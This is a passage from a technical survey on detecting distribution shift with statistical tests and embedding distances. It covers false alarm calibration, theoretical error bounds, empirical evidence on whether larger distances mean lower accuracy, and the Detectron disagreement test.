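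This guarantee requires the exact value of μ. In Leong's simulations, the false alarm rate over 500 prompts was between 0% and 0.8% when μ was known, and between 1.0% and 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores. The betting test took 36 prompts on average to detect a shift, compared with 28 for a KS monitor with the same reference scores. To use the betting test with embeddings, one would first have to reduce each embedding to a single number, such as its distance from the nearest reference embeddings.

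### Calibrating on ordinary variation

Cobb and colleagues simulate streams by sampling at random, so their streams don't reproduce the patterns of a real one, such as busy nights or winter infections. A monitor that has the intended false alarm rate on shuffled data can have a much higher one in use.

Leong measured this effect for one of the safety classifiers. The monitor's false alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts like those used for calibration. It was 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, code and long conversations. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%.

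The mixture stood in for production traffic and came from existing collections of prompts. Leong had also removed every prompt that the classifier scored as probably harmful, which excluded 62% of the creative writing, so the increase might be larger with real traffic. The monitor used classifier scores, and the size of the effect could differ for embeddings. But the cause, a reference set less varied than ordinary traffic, would affect embedding distances in the same way.

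False alarms were also the main weakness in Leong's larger experiment, which had 800 simulated streams. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream that contained a shift. It failed in 106 cases because it raised an alarm before the shift began or also raised one in a matching stream without a shift. Leong set each threshold so that about 3% of unshifted streams would exceed it, but the measured rates for the four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Each threshold came from only 50 unshifted streams, so it depended mostly on the two or three most extreme ones.

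Methods that accumulate evidence may be even more sensitive to poor calibration. In a simulation, Leong found that a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a stream with only 4% harmful prompts, while the KS monitor needed 20%. But on the mixed harmless prompts, the cumulative-sum test gave a false alarm in nearly every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

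A hospital can set its threshold from its own history by measuring the distance between the images from each week of the past year and a fixed reference set from an earlier period, then choosing a value near the top of the 52 distances. This threshold would allow for ordinary differences between weeks, which a permutation test on individual images would count as shifts. But 52 distances are too few to estimate a false alarm rate of 1% with any precision, however many images each week contains.

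The hospital would also need to check that the classifier worked well throughout that year. If a faulty scanner was in use for three months, its images would raise the threshold, and the monitor might miss the same fault in future. Even with good data, a threshold that allows for every season will miss some small shifts that a comparison with the same season would detect. If it has enough images, the hospital would do better to match the season, time of day and scanner first, and then calibrate on the remaining variation.

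## Whether a larger embedding distance means a less accurate model

Suppose a hospital has calibrated its test carefully, and this month's X-rays lie further from the reference set than those of any ordinary month. The fourth premise in the case for embedding distances is that this larger distance is related to the classifier's accuracy. Researchers have moved embeddings a long way without changing the classifier's outputs, so the relationship doesn't always hold. Distance could still be a useful guide if larger shifts usually reduced accuracy more. There is some theoretical support for this, but only under conditions that are hard to check, and the experimental results are mixed.

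### A bound from smooth errors

Let z be an embedding and r(z) the classifier's expected loss on images with that embedding. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, r(z) is the probability of an error. The risk is the average of r(z) over a set of images, written R₁ for the reference set and R₂ for the candidate set.

The simplest bound on the change in risk needs two assumptions. One is that r is the same function in both sets, so images with the same embedding are equally difficult at both hospitals. The other is that r is L-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

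|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ L ‖a − b‖

Now pair each reference embedding aᵢ with a candidate embedding bᵢ, as in the definition of the Wasserstein distance W. The difference in risk is

|R₁ − R₂| = |(1/n) Σ (r(aᵢ) − r(bᵢ))| ≤ (1/n) Σ |r(aᵢ) − r(bᵢ)| ≤ L · (1/n) Σ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest total distance, so

|R₁ − R₂| ≤ L W

For example, if L is 0.02 and W is 3, the error rate can't differ by more than 6 percentage points.

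Under these assumptions, the error rate can change only slightly when the distance is small. A large distance allows a large change but doesn't imply one. Suppose r depends only on the first coordinate of the embedding, and a new scanner adds 100 to the second. With L = 0.02, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't change by more than 1, and the actual change is 0. A large shift can also make the classifier more accurate, for example if the second hospital sees mostly clear-cut cases.

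The energy distance E gives a similar bound with a different measure of smoothness:

|R₁ − R₂| ≤ B √(E/2)

B is the norm of r in the function space associated with the energy distance's kernel, and it is larger when r varies sharply.

A hospital can't use either bound as a guarantee, because estimating L or B requires labelled images from the whole region where the new embeddings lie. For error rates, a finite L may not exist. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia at the point where the classifier switches from "normal" to "pneumonia". The error rate jumps from 30% just before that point to 70% just after it, which is impossible with a finite L. The assumption that r stays the same can also fail. In the earlier children's hospital example, W was 0, but accuracy was 8 percentage points lower than at the adult hospital.

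### A bound from disagreement between classifiers

Another well-known bound does not require smoothness. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier h from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers on a set of embeddings. They proved that

error₂(h) ≤ error₁(h) + D + λ

The term D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two classifiers disagree at the first hospital and how often they disagree at the second. The term λ is the smallest error, summed over the two hospitals, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

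The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about an image, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So error₂(h) is at most error₂(h*) plus their rate of disagreement at the second hospital.
2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than at the first hospital.
3. When two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement at the first hospital is at most error₁(h) + error₁(h*).

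Adding these up gives error₁(h) + D + error₁(h*) + error₂(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

If the first hospital's error rate is 5%, D is 20% and λ is 3%, the error rate at the second hospital is at most 28%, but it could also be 5% or 2%. With a flexible family of classifiers, D is often so large that the bound is useless. For example, Zech and colleagues' network distinguished NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones more than 99.9% of the time. If two classifiers in the family disagree exactly where that network predicts "Mount Sinai", D is at least 0.998. But the pneumonia classifier's AUROC was only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai.

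One can estimate D without labels, but estimating λ requires labels from both hospitals. Embeddings may lack information that a radiologist would use, so λ may not be small even if a good radiologist could read both sets of images. That ability is a reasonable argument for a small λ on the images themselves, but people often apply it to embeddings too.

### Matching embeddings with opposite labels

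Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* where the embeddings match perfectly and the classifier fails completely. Each input is a single number. The reference inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are labeled 1 above −0.5 and 0 below. The candidate inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are labeled 1 below 1.5 and 0 above. A single rule that assigns 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere would label every input in both sets correctly.

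Now suppose an encoder adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive input. Both sets of embeddings are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two distributions is 0. But inputs labeled 1 have embeddings above 0.5 in the reference set and below 0.5 in the candidate set. A classifier that is perfect on the reference set will be wrong about every candidate input.

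For any classifier on these embeddings, the two error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 1. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but it allows an error rate of 100%. λ was 0 on the raw inputs. The relation between inputs and labels is the same in both sets, so the inputs have a covariate shift, which the encoder turns into a concept shift in the embeddings.

Zhao and colleagues studied a training method designed to make embeddings from two sources match. In monitoring, people normally fix the encoder before the candidate set arrives, so an exact match would be very unlikely. Partial matches are more plausible, because feature collapse can place unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones with different labels.

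### Detectable shifts that do no harm

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, each taken from all the way around. Rabanser and colleagues used the views from 0 to 175 degrees as reference data and the views from 180 to 355 degrees as candidate data. Their tests clearly detected this shift, and correctly found none when the angles were mixed at random. The classifier was no less accurate on the new angles, so they judged it safe to keep using.

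They could make that judgement because they had labels. For cases where labels are scarce, they proposed having an expert label only the images that look most typical of the candidate set. A second classifier, trained to tell the two sets apart, picks out these images, as it did the sixes in MNIST. The shift counts as harmful if the original classifier is too inaccurate on those images.

In the experiments, accuracy on the selected images approximated accuracy on all the new data well, and it required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images. For example, rotating, moving and zooming handwritten digits lowered the classifier's accuracy well below its usual level, both on the selected digits and on the altered data as a whole.

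Images selected for being unusual are not a representative sample, though. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's new images come from a faulty scanner, and that the classifier correctly classifies 50% of these and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but nearly all of the most unusual images will come from the faulty scanner, so an estimate based on them will be about 50%. This helps to find the fault but is misleading as an estimate of overall accuracy. The estimate can also be too high if the most unusual images happen to be easy to classify.

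If the model's accuracy is about 90%, the hospital could estimate it with a standard error of 3 percentage points by labelling 100 randomly chosen images. A random sample would also reveal a change in labelling policy, which no ranking of the images can target. If the budget allows, the hospital should label some images chosen at random and some chosen by ranking.

### Distance and damage in the WILDS datasets

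Betthauser and colleagues measured distance and performance on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. They compared each model's training data with test data from a shifted source, using the subsampling procedure from the previous section. The table gives the range of distances across subsamples and how far the model's performance score fell.

| Dataset | Energy distance | Local energy distance | Fall in score |
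|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 8.8–9.3 | 24.3–25.0 | 0.484 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 9.0–9.9 | 7.4–7.5 | 0.079 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 0.08–0.10 | 3.8–3.9 | 0.202 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | 0.38–0.43 | 7.3–7.4 | 0.063 |

The energy distances for Camelyon17 and CivilComments are nearly the same, but the tissue classifier's score fell from 0.965 to 0.481, while the comment classifier's fell only from 0.979 to 0.900. The molecule model's score fell more than the comment classifier's, even though its energy distance was about 100 times smaller. Across the four datasets, the rank correlation between energy distance and the drop in score is 0. It is 0.4 for the local energy distance and −0.8 for the distance between persistence diagrams.

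Four datasets are far too few to estimate a general relationship, and their results are not directly comparable. Each dataset had its own encoder, so the distances are on different scales. The scores are not all accuracies either, since on PovertyMap, for example, models estimate wealth as a number. The table therefore doesn't show whether a larger distance, measured with the same encoder, is associated with a larger drop in performance.

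PovertyMap has two test sets, which allows a small check with a single encoder. The model's score was 0.041 lower on the test set from familiar sources than on the training data, although the energy distance between them was no larger than between two subsamples of the training data. The score was only a further 0.022 lower on the test set from new sources, although the energy distance between the two test sets was about 0.36. About two thirds of the total drop therefore came with almost no measured shift. That part of the drop was probably the usual gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

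In their experiments on handwritten digits, which also used different encoders, the energy distance was smaller when the two sets had no digits in common than when only the proportions differed. Yet accuracy fell much further when the sets had no digits in common, from 99.9% to 0, because the classifier could not name a digit outside its training set. A change in proportions lowered it only from 99.8% to 90.9%. In a further experiment, they varied the proportions of the digits gradually. As the proportions moved further apart, accuracy fell and the test detected the shift more often. Distance may be a better guide to accuracy within one kind of shift than between different kinds.

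### Predicting accuracy without labels

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data directly. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2021) used embedding distances to do this. They made many altered copies of a labelled dataset, for example by changing the images' backgrounds and colours. For each copy, they measured the classifier's accuracy and the Fréchet distance between the copy's embeddings and those of the training set. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, so they fitted a regression to these measurements and used it to predict accuracy on new datasets.

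This method puts the distance on a meaningful scale for one encoder, but it assumes that new shifts behave like the artificial ones. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* and found that the Fréchet distance and other common distances did not give reliable predictions under natural shifts. A simpler measure, the "difference of confidences", did better. It is the classifier's average confidence on the reference set minus its average confidence on the candidate set. If a classifier is 90% accurate on the reference set and its average confidence falls from 92% to 85% on the candidate set, the simplest version predicts 83% accuracy there. On several difficult natural shifts, their method cut the prediction error by almost half.

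Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) improved on this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They used labelled reference data to choose a confidence threshold such that the fraction of inputs above it equalled the classifier's accuracy. Their predicted accuracy was the fraction of candidate inputs above the same threshold. For example, if a classifier had 90% accuracy, 90% of reference inputs would be above the threshold, and if 78% of candidate inputs were above it, the predicted accuracy would be 78%. Their predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also showed that no method can work for every shift, because predicting accuracy without assumptions is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

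Embeddings can still help predict accuracy if one measures the distance between classes instead of the distance between datasets. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that a large gap between two datasets does not necessarily mean low accuracy. They grouped the candidate embeddings by predicted class and found that the distance between the groups' centres was strongly related to accuracy. It makes sense that a classifier would struggle when its classes overlap, however far the embeddings as a whole have moved.

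A serious weakness of confidence scores is that a network can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A large embedding distance may give a warning in these cases.

### Distance and errors in vulnerability detection

Ievtushenko and colleagues found that a classifier trained to detect security flaws in program code was less accurate on functions far from its training data. They sorted 1,690 test functions, half of them flawed and half repaired, into ten equal groups by distance from the nearest training function. The classifier, a fine-tuned CodeBERT model, correctly classified 83.4% of functions in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, which is no better than guessing. The share of repaired functions it wrongly flagged as vulnerable rose from 16.7% in the nearest group to 63.1% in the farthest.

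The distance was much less informative about a single function. Its rank correlation with errors was only 0.157, and it ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.593. A correlation this weak is compatible with a large drop in accuracy across groups, because each answer is either right or wrong. Even if accuracy fell steadily from 83% to 48%, the correlation would be only about 0.2. The distance is too weak a signal for a developer to decide which warnings to ignore, but it can help to sort code into batches. Accuracy was 71.6% in the nearest three groups and 53.4% in the farthest four.

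They also used distances computed with CodeBERT, without fine-tuning, to predict the errors of a different model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, but its average confidence only fell from about 81% to 78%. The difference of confidences would therefore have predicted a 3-point fall in accuracy, when the actual fall was 14 points. Distance was still a weak guide to individual errors, with an AUROC of 0.556.

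The relationship between distance and accuracy was less consistent across types of shift. Functions with flaws disclosed in 2024 were farthest from the training data, with a mean distance of 0.705, and the CodeBERT classifier labeled 57.4% of them correctly. Functions from unfamiliar projects were closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy on them was only 51.7%. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that distance alone does not determine how much harm a shift does. These two groups are weak evidence for that, because they contain only about 120 and 150 pairs of functions. The 5.7-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

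Their results for different kinds of flaw are stronger evidence. Out-of-bounds writes, where a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, had a mean distance of 0.546 and an accuracy of 72.2%. Use-after-free flaws, where a program uses memory it has already released, had almost the same mean distance, 0.566, but an accuracy of only 54.2%. There were more than 230 functions of each kind, so the difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. Use-after-free flaws are probably just harder to recognise in a short piece of code. Their low accuracy also counts against Ievtushenko and colleagues' claim that severe failure requires a large distance.

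The direction of a shift may also matter. Among the groups of repaired functions, only those from unfamiliar projects were, on average, closer to the centre of the vulnerable training functions than to the centre of the repaired ones, and the difference was small. A shift towards the wrong class should cause more errors than an equally long shift in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output, but a plain distance is the same for both.

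### One input shift with very different damage

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) gives the clearest evidence against using embedding distance to rank shifts by how much harm they do. It used sales records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic for eight classification tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or sales office. The models were trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020.

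Lee measured the damage as a loss of coverage in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Coverage is the fraction of inputs whose set contains the correct label. Conformal prediction uses labelled validation data to decide how inclusive the sets must be to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, here 90%. The 90% guarantee assumes that the new data resemble the validation data, so coverage can fall after a shift.

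An MMD test and a classifier two-sample test detected a shift in all eight tasks, and the classifier could tell old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time. Yet coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. The rank correlation between the size of the detected shift and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19.

The models were decision trees that take table columns directly as input, so the tests presumably compared those columns and not embeddings. But the problem would remain with embeddings from a shared encoder, because five of the tasks used the same table of sales documents and their inputs therefore shifted in the same way.

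| Task on sales documents | Loss of coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Payment terms | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 71.2 |
| Delivery terms | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 0.1 |

Any distance between the old and new inputs must be the same for all five tasks, apart from sampling noise, so it can't rank them. Distances between embeddings from each task's own model could differ, but Lee did not test such embeddings.

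The damage also depended on the model. For shipping conditions, one type of decision-tree model lost 71.6 points of coverage, while another, CatBoost, lost 1.1 on the same data. Lee attributes this to some models relying heavily on a single column. In the tasks with the worst losses, that column was often a document number, and hardly any of its values appeared both before and after the shift. Lee measured each model's reliance as the top column's share of total importance. Over the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the loss of coverage. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and a small neural network (0.43), so the share isn't a general substitute for a distance. The results still fit the idea that damage depends on whether the model uses the features that have shifted.

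Coverage and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In the shipping task, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell sharply. The study's findings are therefore evidence about coverage, and embedding distance might have correlated differently with accuracy. Confidence would have misled users too, because in the three worst tasks the models became more certain after the shift.

### A distance that includes the labels

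The best result for distances so far comes from Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TABMF*. Their method produces one vector for a whole labelled table, so the distance between two datasets is the distance between two vectors. It starts from a tabular foundation model, which is a network trained on many artificial tables to predict missing labels from labelled examples. They used two such networks, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5, and trained them further in this way:

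1. Generate an artificial labelled table.
2. Make two different versions of it by sampling rows, keeping only some of the columns, and altering some of the values.
3. Train the network to give the two versions similar vectors, and to give versions of different tables different vectors.

This is the same idea as SimCLR, with tables instead of images. Training each network took about 300 GPU hours.

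Researchers tested whether larger embedding distances mean less accurate models on nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data. For each task, they sampled up to 8,192 rows each from the ordinary and shifted test data. They compared the cosine distance between the two samples' vectors with the average accuracy loss that TableShift reports across many models. These losses ranged from 1.9 percentage points for predicting unemployment to 35.2 points for predicting students' answers in an online tutoring system.

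The rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy was 0.933 for the version built on TabICLv2 and 0.917 for the one built on TabPFN-2.5. It was 0.850 for TabICLv2 without the extra training and 0.733 for a collection of hand-designed statistics. The result may be better than in the WILDS comparison partly because every task used the same encoder, which was not the case there.

With nine tasks, a correlation of 0.933 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.7 to 0.99. This is good evidence for some relationship, but not for a precise one. Kamel and colleagues avoid claiming that one encoder is better than another on such a small sample.

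The encoder needs the labels of the shifted data as well as the inputs, so a hospital without labels could not use this distance. Anyone who has those labels can measure the loss of accuracy directly. The labels also let the vector reflect concept shift, so the high correlation doesn't show that an unlabelled distance would work. The method is more useful for comparing many labelled datasets without training a set of models on each one.

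### Testing for harm with disagreeing classifiers

An embedding distance may not reflect harm, so another approach is to design a test around the classifier's task. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposed such a test, called Detectron. It checks whether the training data determine the answers on the new inputs. If another classifier can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on those inputs, the original classifier's answers there are hard to trust.

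For a classifier f, the test works like this:

1. Train a new classifier g of the same type. Reward it for correct answers on the training data, and for answers that differ from f's on the candidate set.
2. Remove the candidate inputs on which g and f disagree. Train another classifier to disagree on the remaining ones, and continue until there are up to five.
3. Record the fraction of candidate inputs on which at least one new classifier disagreed with f.
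4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with held-out reference inputs in place of the candidate set. Report a harmful shift if the candidate set's fraction is above the 95th percentile of these results.

The reward for disagreement has to be small, or g would simply give up accuracy on the training data. With m candidate inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues give each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1). Disagreeing on all of them is then worth less than one additional correct answer on the training data. With only two classes, g can learn to disagree from flipped labels. With N classes, they minimise

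−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x)

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. This lowers the probability of f's answer and spreads the rest over the other classes.

A second version of the test averages the probabilities from f and the new classifiers, then computes the entropy of the average. This entropy is high when the classifiers disagree or are unsure. A KS test then compares the entropies for the candidate set with those for held-out reference inputs.

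Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that made their classifiers less accurate: CIFAR-10.1, tissue slides from a new hospital in Camelyon17, and heart disease records from different health systems. The table gives the power at a significance level of 0.05, measured on 100 candidate sets of each size. The last column is for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Shift | Candidate inputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other method | Mahalanobis |
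|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Detectron's advantage was largest on small candidate sets. With ten tissue slides, it had a power of 0.97, while the best alternative, a deep kernel test, had 0.42. With 50 heart disease records, an ordinary classifier two-sample test did almost as well as the better version of Detectron.

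Some direct evidence also links disagreement to errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues removed the CIFAR inputs on which the classifiers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose. The classifier was therefore wrong more often on the inputs that were easiest to disagree about.

But these experiments don't show whether the test also flags harmless shifts, because all three shifts were harmful. Something like the COIL-100 angles would be a useful test case. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the original may be right. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that enough disagreement on new candidate inputs implies a covariate shift, but they don't prove that it implies a drop in accuracy.

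The test can also miss a harmful shift. If the family of classifiers is too rigid, no member of it can fit the training data and still disagree with f on the candidate set, even if f's predictions there are wrong. Like any test without labels for the new data, Detectron also can't detect pure concept shift. It takes more compute than a simple distance, since 100 calibration runs with up to five classifiers each can require 500 rounds of training. A hospital can do most of this work before the new images arrive, and each round can be short because it starts from the existing classifier. The hospital also has to stop each round early enough, because with too much training the new classifiers learn to disagree on almost everything in both the reference and candidate sets.
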